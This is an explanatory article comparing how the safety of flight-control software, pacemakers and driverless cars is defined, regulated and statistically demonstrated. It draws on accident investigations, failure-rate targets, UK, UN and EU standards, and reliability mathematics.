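# Can AI that controls moving machines be trusted? A comparison with flight software and implanted medical devices

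## How software that moves things can hurt people, and what trusting it means

Software is safety-critical if its failure or wrong behaviour can injure or kill people. It positions the control surfaces of airliners, times the pulses of pacemakers, and steers and brakes driverless cars. The label depends more on the possible harm than on the technology. *Safety-Critical Systems* (Thomas, 2017) uses the size of the risk to distinguish safety-critical systems, such as the interlocking between railway signals and points, from those that are only safety-related, such as the temperature controller in a domestic oven.

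Aircraft makers, implant makers and their regulators have been judging software that can injure people for decades. Driverless cars and robots raise the same problem with a different kind of software. Marta Kwiatkowska, a computer scientist at Oxford, discussed both kinds in her Royal Society Milner Award lecture in November 2018. The Royal Society's summary, *When to trust a self-driving car* (2018), covers implantable medical devices, self-driving cars and robots, and raises the question of how to ensure that a system behaves correctly when its surroundings are uncertain. Kwiatkowska's slides for a later version of the talk, also titled *When to trust a self-driving car* (2019), use the pacemaker as a worked example. Researchers had built a mathematical model of the device, joined it to a model of the heart, and used an algorithm to check whether the two together kept to a safe heart rate.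 In the same slides, she wrote that the machine learning in a driverless car's perception software "does not offer guarantees". Most of the difficulty in judging AI-controlled machines comes from this difference between the two kinds of software.

### From sensor to physical effect

An aircraft, a pacemaker and a driverless car all run a control loop. A sensor measures something, a computer calculates a command, and an actuator (a motor, brake, valve, pump or electrode) turns the command into a physical effect. The sensors then measure the result and the cycle repeats, many times a second in an aircraft or a car.

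An airliner's elevators are hinged surfaces at the tail that tip the nose up or down. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick has no direct mechanical link to them, so even the pilot's commands go through computers. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, documented how this control loop works. Small vanes on the fuselage line up with the airflow to measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three independent units process the readings and send the flight control computers that angle 16 times a second and the aircraft's pitch 50 times a second. One of three primary computers acts as master and calculates a position for every control surface. Electrical signals then go to hydraulic actuators, which move the elevators, while sensors report how far the surfaces have moved so that the computers can correct the command.

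On 7 October 2008, one of the three units that report the airflow angle to the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 began sending false readings, and at 37,000 feet the computers commanded the nose down. The elevators moved at about 15 degrees a second, fast enough to go from neutral to full nose-down in one second. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

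A pacemaker's actuator is an electrode that delivers electrical pulses to the heart, and the heart muscle does all the mechanical work. The generator holds a battery and electronics, and its leads run to the heart muscle, where they both sense the heart's own electrical activity and deliver pulses. *Transient Decrease in Ventricular Sensing Secondary to Left Lung Collapse* gives typical signal sizes of 1.5 to 5 millivolts in the atria, the upper chambers, and 5 to 25 in the ventricles, which do most of the pumping. If a signal passes a set threshold, the device counts a natural beat and withholds its pulse. If no beat arrives in time, it delivers the pulse. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a paper on pacemaker logic, describes the longest permitted wait as the lower rate interval and says the device should never pace faster than a set upper rate. With a lower rate of 60 beats a minute, the wait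 is one second. The pulse shifts the voltage across the membranes of nearby heart cells until, as *Energy Saving in Permanent Cardiac Pacing* explains, channels in the membrane open and the cells produce an electrical signal of their own. That signal spreads and the muscle contracts.

In a driverless car, the software has much more to do between sensing and acting. It takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Kwiatkowska's slides list its tasks: computer vision, which picks out objects; sensor fusion, which combines data from the different sensors; prediction of what other road users will do; planning; and control, which sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. An airliner has instruments that measure airspeed and the angle of the airflow, but no instrument measures whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The software has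 to infer that from a great many pixel values, and every later step depends on the inference.

### Why these errors differ from errors in office software

A moving machine carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2,000 kg car at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) therefore carries ½ × 2,000 × 13.4², or about 180,000 joules, roughly what it would have after falling nine metres. At twice the speed it carries four times as much. The software directs this energy but supplies none of it, so a steering command that uses very little electrical power can send all of it into a wall or a person.

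A pacemaker can kill even though its pulses carry very little energy. An animal experiment in *Symbiotic cardiac pacemaker* used 3-volt pulses lasting half a millisecond. Through a lead with a resistance of 500 ohms, which is in the normal range, such a pulse delivers about nine millionths of a joule, some twenty billion times less than the car carries. But a pacemaker that misses the heart's natural beats may fire at the wrong point in the cycle, and *Temporary pacing following cardiac surgery*, a guide for surgical teams, warns that this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood.

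So software that moves things has to act on time to be correct. A payroll figure that arrives two seconds late is still right. *Model checking and strategy synthesis for mobile autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) gives the probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds as an example of a safety property, and an airbag that opens after that has failed, even if it otherwise works perfectly. The car in the example above travels 13 centimetres in ten milliseconds and nearly seven metres in half a second.

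Lost data can be restored from a backup, but an injury can't be undone that way. In a machine that moves, even a mild error can hurt people. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the US investigators' account, which lists minor injuries to 22 of the 124 people on board. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified one of the computers that control the elevators as a possible contributor. According to the European regulator, in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the fault, if uncorrected, could in the worst case cause an elevator movement that could exceed what the aircraft's structure can take.

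These systems also differ in whether the people they could hurt have consented. Airline passengers buy a ticket and pacemaker patients agree to an operation, though they may know little about the software. A pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car hasn't agreed to anything and gets none of the car's convenience.

The usual remedy for a misbehaving program is to close it, and engineers like machines that fail safe, meaning that a failure leaves them in a harmless state. Thomas uses this idea to distinguish safety from reliability, since a car that often fails to start may be perfectly safe though very unreliable. An aircraft in cruise cannot be safely shut down. The Qantas crew landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down, and until then had to keep flying with the same computers, which commanded a second, less severe pitch-down within three minutes of the first. Switching off an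 implant is similarly dangerous for a patient whose heart cannot keep up a rhythm unaided. A car is an intermediate case because it can usually pull over, but if it stops in a live traffic lane, it endangers whoever is behind it.

### Harm, hazard, risk and evidence

Safety engineers give the words harm, hazard and risk narrow meanings. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which adapted its definitions from an international standard, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a driverless car nearing a crossing with mud on its camera. If nobody is crossing, no harm follows. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, which lets engineers compare a very rare reactor meltdown with a fairly common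 car crash.

No machine has zero risk. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level a society accepts in a particular context. The National Academies point out that people tolerate a different risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft flying commercially, and that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than anyone would accept from flying today. Thomas calls "how safe is safe enough" a social question rather than a scientific or engineering one, though regulators turn the answer into numerical failure-rate targets.

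Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a system, before and during its use. In many industries engineers present it as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Assurance draws on verification, which shows that the software does what its written requirements say, and validation, which shows that those requirements are right for the real world. In Kwiatkowska's pacemaker example, the basic requirement is to maintain 60 to 100 beats a minute, and verification can establish that the software does so. But some patients' hearts fail to speed up during exercise, and a steady 60 may be wrong for them. A device could pass verification and still leave such a patient breathless on the stairs. Kwiatkowska's slides accordingly treat pacemakers that adapt to exercise and stress as a separate case, with a more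 demanding guarantee.

All of this evidence holds only within the system's operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks its makers designed it for. The National Academies give the example of a driverless car restricted to daytime driving on dry freeways. Narrowing the domain is a sound way to make a machine safer, but only if the machine stays inside it. That is hard in what the National Academies call an "open world", such as a road, where there may be obstacles, vehicles and road conditions that nobody has mapped or modelled in advance. A pacemaker's surroundings also vary, from patient to patient and over the years, but its basic timing logic handles only a few electrical signals.

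### Written rules and learned behaviour

The pacemaker's rule (wait this long, and fire if no beat comes) is conventional software, meaning that people wrote its behaviour as explicit instructions. Another engineer can read the rule and argue with it. Conventional software still fails, but Thomas explains that it does not wear out as a corroding pipe does. It fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, designing or building it. The mistake remains in the software and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances come together.

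Engineers don't write the rules that learned software follows. They collect examples, such as a large set of street images with the pedestrians labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its errors on those examples become small. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and a large one contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In slides from 2018, Kwiatkowska used the example of PilotNet, a network from the chip company NVIDIA that learned to keep and change lanes from data on human driving. She calls the method "programming by pattern matching, not logic". Conventional software typically mishandles an awkward case because the programmer overlooked a condition, whereas learned software typically goes wrong in situations unlike anything in its training data, and engineers will not find a faulty line of code behind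 the mistake.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that such software is safe. Kwiatkowska showed a slide about bad news from the roads and asked how this could happen "if we have 99.9% accuracy". A network that classifies ten images a second and gets 99.9 per cent of them right makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. Most of those mistakes will be harmless because they affect a single image of something unimportant, but the percentage does not show which ones are dangerous.

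Both sorts of software can be found in the same kind of machine. Kwiatkowska describes the driverless car as a mixture of old and new technologies, and *Show, Don't Tell* describes an attempt to have a computer learn pacemaker logic from demonstrations. Still, most of what aviation and the implant makers know about checking software comes from working with the conventional kind.

### Trust and trustworthiness

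Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is how far the system merits it. People can trust a system more or less than it merits, and Kwiatkowska calls these errors overtrust and undertrust in her slides. In an article on her research, the news service Science in Poland asks whether readers would trust an autonomous car enough to send their children to school in it, and mentions that some drivers come close to panic with an autopilot switched on. Neither that panic nor the calm of a driver who has stopped watching the road is evidence of how trustworthy the car is.

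Researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) assumes that trustworthiness consists of certification and explanation, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) organise their overview, *When to Trust AI*, around the same two concepts. Certification in their sense rests on a provable guarantee that a network's decision is correct, which is evidence about the machine. An explanation of why a network braked may be useful because it exposes a fault, but it may also just make people feel better about a machine that is no safer than before. Kwiatkowska and Zhang present their techniques as ways to increase trust in AI systems, but more trust is an improvement only where the system is trustworthy.

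Very few airline passengers could explain how a plane's elevator works, but they board anyway, relying largely on the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. Kwiatkowska (FedCSIS 2023) similarly argued that for people to trust vehicles, both the vehicles and the regulation have to be fit for purpose. Fitness depends on the purpose, so a claim that a car is trustworthy has to specify where it will drive and how much risk is tolerable there. A car that deserves trust on a dry freeway at noon may not deserve it on an icy street at night.

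## Deciding how safe the machine must be

Engineers set a safety target by working out what could go wrong, how bad each outcome would be and how often people could tolerate it. They repeat the first step, hazard analysis, until the design no longer changes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses fire as an example. Designers first try to eliminate the hazard by removing whatever could burn or ignite. If that isn't possible, they add a system that puts fires out, and must then analyse how that system might fail.

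*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner makers, describes two ways to analyse failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers assume that one component has failed and trace the effects upwards through the aircraft's systems. In a fault tree, they start from a bad outcome, such as the nose pitching down without a command from the pilots, as happened on Qantas flight 72, where people were hurt. They then work down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

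Neither search helps much with a hazard that people overlook or underrate. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of safety engineering. Their example is the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty airflow-angle sensor.

### One in a billion flight hours

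Once the engineers have a list of failure conditions, they grade each one by severity. The FAA uses five classes and gives each a highest permitted rate, averaged over flight hours. (10⁻³ means one in a thousand, 10⁻⁹ one in a billion.)

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
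| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

From minor upwards, each step in severity cuts the permitted rate a hundredfold. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is, so designers duplicate components. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit for catastrophic conditions. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so if engineers cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts it as one failure. Two computers running the same program share its mistakes, which is one reason why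 regulators judge software mainly by how carefully people developed it.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough estimate and an assumed number of failure conditions. The FAA traces it to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. A severe accident then happened about once in a million flight hours, and the British roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system at once, so the authority assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. Assuming 1,000 conditions would have given 10⁻¹⁰. A later European advisory text, *AMJ 25.1309*, says that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

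A second derivation starts from the rule's wording, which requires that a catastrophic condition should not be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, or 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. For an event to be unlikely in that time, its rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

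Both routes give the same number, but it applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. If all 100 conditions were exactly at their limit, an aircraft type that flew 1.5 × 10⁸ hours would have about 15 catastrophic failures. Airliners do better than that. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights. At 90 minutes a flight, this is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from all causes, including pilots and weather, so in that year at least, system failures stayed within the British budget. The FAA has kept the old values because the service record under them has been acceptable. It also warns that they are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

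### A patient who needs the device

Implant makers have no equivalent of aviation's table of permitted failure rates. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer writes down its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It then reduces each risk by changing the design if possible, otherwise by adding protective measures, and as a last resort by warning the user. If the remaining risk, called the residual risk, exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and no practicable measure would reduce it further, the manufacturer may still go ahead if it can show from data and medical literature that the device's benefit outweighs the risk. It then repeats the judgement for all the residual risks together.

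This allows failure rates that would be unacceptable in an airliner. Suppose one pacemaker in 1,000 stops working each year. An implant runs for 8,760 hours a year, so the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition in an aircraft. But if a patient has, say, a one in ten chance of dying that year without a pacemaker, refusing the device would be far more dangerous than accepting it. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in a device for someone with only occasional dizziness.

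Weighing the risk against the benefit is comparatively simple here because the same person has both. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* states that the public accepts certain risks when it sees enough benefit in return. Bloomfield and Rushby add that whether a risk is tolerable depends on who bears it and who benefits, and on a road these are often different people.

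### Better than which driver?

Someone who takes a driverless car could usually have gone with a human driver, so most proposed standards compare these cars with human drivers. The least demanding standard is that the cars should be safer overall than the average driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists two formal engineering versions of this kind of comparison, "positive risk balance" and GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which measures a new system against those already in use. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car could be safer than average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

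Britain has chosen a different human benchmark, the "careful and competent" driver. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as such drivers, and to make roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The phrase is already the legal benchmark for people who drive, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on ten draft principles, describes how the standard was chosen. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. When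 an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against.

Some critics called the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a higher, measurable standard, and that trying to would delay cars that could already be preventing injuries. It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions, because British deployments will be too small for some time to show whether a car had met it. Instead, it wants to judge how cars behave, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, which would match the proficiency of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

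The British reasoning has a gap because a list of good human habits may not cover a mistake that no human would make. The government infers that the roads will become safer overall if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver. That is plausible for the mistakes people make, but the government accepts in the same document that these vehicles may bring different risks. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

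The comparison with a careful driver is now part of international rules. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver and that its maker must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk. Makers largely decide how to apply the comparison. A proposed revision to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would be asked to explain how they use it, but no single approach would be presumed better than another, so two companies could meet the same requirement with rather different cars.

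A footnote in the European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing these vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show an absence of unreasonable risk. According to guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data and does not account for how well careful drivers perform. The Commission left the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The United States had no comparable federal regulation as of that month, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

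### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, while aviation counts failures per hour. Multiplying deaths per mile by speed in miles per hour gives deaths per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby give the American death rate as a little over 10 per billion miles and consider a target of one per billion, assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour. Driving a billion miles at that speed takes 40 million hours, so the target is 1 ÷ 40,000,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Their report prints 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 16 times too high. The printed figure appears to be the number of hours, 4 × 10⁷, with a minus sign mistakenly added to the exponent.

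| Standard | Deaths per billion miles | Deaths per hour at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver | About 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EU indicative figure | 4 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Ten times better than average | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 times better | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 times better | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 50 miles per hour, every figure in the right-hand column for a per-mile standard would double. The table has no row for "careful and competent" because nobody has given that standard a number.

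The last two rows come from Bloomfield and Rushby, who write that it is "widely accepted" that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would make them about as safe as airliners, or safer. The corrected arithmetic supports the comparison with airliners. If anything, the comparison understates how strict the target for cars is, because 10⁻⁹ is aviation's limit for a single failure condition. The limit for all systems together is 10⁻⁷, so a car at 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would meet a limit 40 times stricter, even though one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people.

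The claim that a factor of 100 is "widely accepted" is much harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold improvement was "nowhere near good enough" because Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. They also cite Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, though they concede that the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the loss. One executive's opinion and one accident show that people can react harshly to a machine, but they do not establish a factor of 100, and none of the British, UN and EU standards contains one.

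Requiring a factor of 100 would also lead to avoidable deaths. If cars ten times safer than today's drivers replaced all of them in the United States, annual deaths would fall from about 35,000 to 3,500. Each year spent waiting for cars 100 times safer would therefore mean about 31,500 avoidable deaths. The best reply is that a public outraged by the remaining 3,500 deaths might ban the cars and lose the benefit anyway. Surveys are needed to find out what people would tolerate.

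### Danger with nothing broken

Aviation's table grades failures, but a driverless car can run someone over while every part of it works as designed. For example, a child might crouch in the road to pick up a ball in front of a car whose perception network was trained on few images of people crouching. The network could miss the child, and the car would not slow down even though its camera, computer and brakes were all working. A fault tree built from component failure rates would not include this accident.

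ISO 21448 calls its approach to such cases "safety of the intended functionality". As the National Academies describe it, the standard complements the older methods by covering systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities, as well as misuse that the makers could have foreseen. Engineers sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. They fix or exclude the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. On an open road, that search has no natural stopping point. The EU regulation likewise requires freedom from unreasonable risk under both "fault" and "non-fault" conditions.

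One way to turn this into a target is to specify the situations. Under the EU regulation, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must at least cut its speed at impact by 20 km/h. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the regulation calculates the shortest warning at which the car still has to avoid a crash:

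time to collision = v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second, 6 is the car's braking in metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds is the delay before it starts to brake, and 0.3 seconds is the time the brakes take to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. The regulation does not assume that the car can avoid the collision if it has less warning than that.

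These rules are easy to check, but they cover only situations someone has written down. To estimate the overall risk, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* proposes using data from vehicles on the road to find how often each situation arises, and simulation to find how likely a crash would then be and how badly it would hurt people. Multiplying these three values for each situation and adding the results gives a single risk figure for the car. Even a very dangerous situation adds nothing to that figure if it is missing from the data.

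### Whose risk goes down

Risk can also shift from one group to another without showing in a single overall figure. Suppose human drivers on certain streets cause ten deaths per billion miles, eight among people in cars and two among pedestrians. A driverless fleet on the same streets causes six, two among people in cars and four among pedestrians. The fleet passes any test of overall improvement because it causes 40 per cent fewer deaths per mile, but it causes twice as many pedestrian deaths.

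The national average can also mislead because it includes harder driving, such as on icy lanes at night. A fleet that keeps to easy roads in good weather should have a lower crash rate even if it drives no better than the people around it. In its tenth draft principle, the UK government therefore says that comparisons should be with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding human drivers in comparable locations and circumstances.

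Its sixth principle covers the pedestrians. It says self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't say how large an increase would be disproportionate, so the minister responsible for authorising the imaginary fleet would have to decide whether it passes.

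## How much testing can prove

Even the best possible test result, a long run with no failures, proves little about whether a machine's failures are rare enough to meet a target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ is high, a clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, engineers stop believing in luck at one chance in 20:

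e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n hours with no failures, a tester can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A thousand hours without a failure give a bound of three failures per thousand hours. The 95 per cent means that a system with a rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95 of every 100 such tests. It isn't the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

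Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at the same time. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The same rule is much easier to meet for implants. To show that fewer than one pacemaker in 1,000 stops working each year, a manufacturer needs 3,000 device-years without such a failure, for example from 3,000 patients followed for one year. That would be a lot for a trial before approval, but a widely used model would reach it in ordinary use.

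### Looking for a shortcut

Two papers from 1993 examined the possible shortcuts and found none that worked at the level of reliability aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would take 114 years to produce a failure. They noted that test budgets rarely covered more than ten copies.

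Because programs fail less often as programmers remove bugs, one shortcut is to fit a curve to the early failure rates and try to predict the rate after later repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

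Separate teams can also write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. As with duplicated components, the gain depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose two versions would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal this, so nobody can confirm independence by testing. Researchers could measure it in less reliable programs, and there it did not hold. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so that different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

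Testing works for a system that seldom has to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing are enough. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance never let designers of emergency shutdown software assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, and any further reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms.

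Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about the software's reliability should predict. If the software has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s), so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. They concluded that even if engineers built a system that met the 10⁻⁹ target, the engineers would not know they had succeeded until the system had been in use for a very long time.

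### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Its benchmarks were the American rates for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive, at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
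|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the 3/n rule. The figures in the second row are much larger because measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 events, so the fleet would have to kill about 96 people before anyone knew its death rate that precisely. The last row also assumes that the cars really are 20 per cent safer, and it requires the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

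Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by assuming 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The three requirements for deaths would then take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years. The fleet size is the easiest assumption to challenge. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads would have already launched its product before finishing the test. Driverless taxis have since covered distances comparable to the smallest of the three requirements for deaths, but the public was already exposed to them too.

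Other assumptions make the totals too low. Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Counting crashes instead of deaths requires far fewer test miles, but a good record on minor crashes is evidence about deaths only to the extent that the same mistakes cause both.

### What prior confidence adds

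The 3/n rule takes no account of how engineers built the system. Conservative Bayesian inference does, by combining the test with a prior, meaning the confidence an assessor already had. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start with a probability p that the software contains no dangerous fault, in which case it will never fail dangerously. If it does contain one, it fails with some probability q each time it has to act. After t demands without a failure, the probability of getting through s more is:

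[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(t+s)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^t]

Nobody knows q, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a fault with a high q would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and one with a tiny q will probably do no harm in the period ahead.

Suppose an assessor thinks a fault is as likely as not (p = 0.5) and wants a prediction for a period as long as the test (s = t). If x is (1 − q)^t, the chance that a fault stays hidden throughout the test, the formula becomes (1 + x²) ÷ (1 + x), which has a minimum of 0.83 at x = 0.41. So the assessor can be at least 83 per cent confident of another period without failure, whatever q is. The other entries come from the same calculation, except the top row, which uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no opinion.

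| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | No failure in an equal period | No failure in a period ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 93% |
| 95% | At least 99% | At least 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the last column as a rule of thumb. After n hours without failure, an assessor with strong prior assurance can expect another 10n. But most of that confidence comes from the prior assurance. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure there is no fault can predict at least a 95 per cent chance of no failure over any period, without testing anything. In the worst case, the test raises this only to 96 per cent. Testing adds much more when the assessor is less certain and the prediction covers a shorter time.

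A manufacturer can therefore start with a few copies. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the copies in service during the first year run for a total of 10⁵ hours. By the tenfold rule, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing would support a prediction for those hours, and ten copies could complete the testing in six weeks. If the year passes without a dangerous failure, those 10⁵ hours support a prediction for 10⁶ hours, so more copies can enter service, and so on.

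*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. It calculates a "confidence horizon", which is how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. A horizon of ten million miles would last ten years at a million miles a year, but only one year if the fleet were ten times larger. A regulator can use the method to work out how fast a fleet may grow at a given level of risk, but people who share the road with the fleet in its first year still bear the risk of gathering the evidence used to justify the second year's driving.

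### When nobody can justify the prior

A figure such as 95 per cent needs evidence of its own. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest this could come from a record of fault-free products from the same development process, or from checking methods known to catch nearly all faults. The record takes a long time to build. If all n earlier products from a process succeeded, and the assessor started with no opinion about the process, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To reach 95 per cent, a company would need 18 earlier products, all successful and all similar to the new one, which few companies could show even for conventional software.

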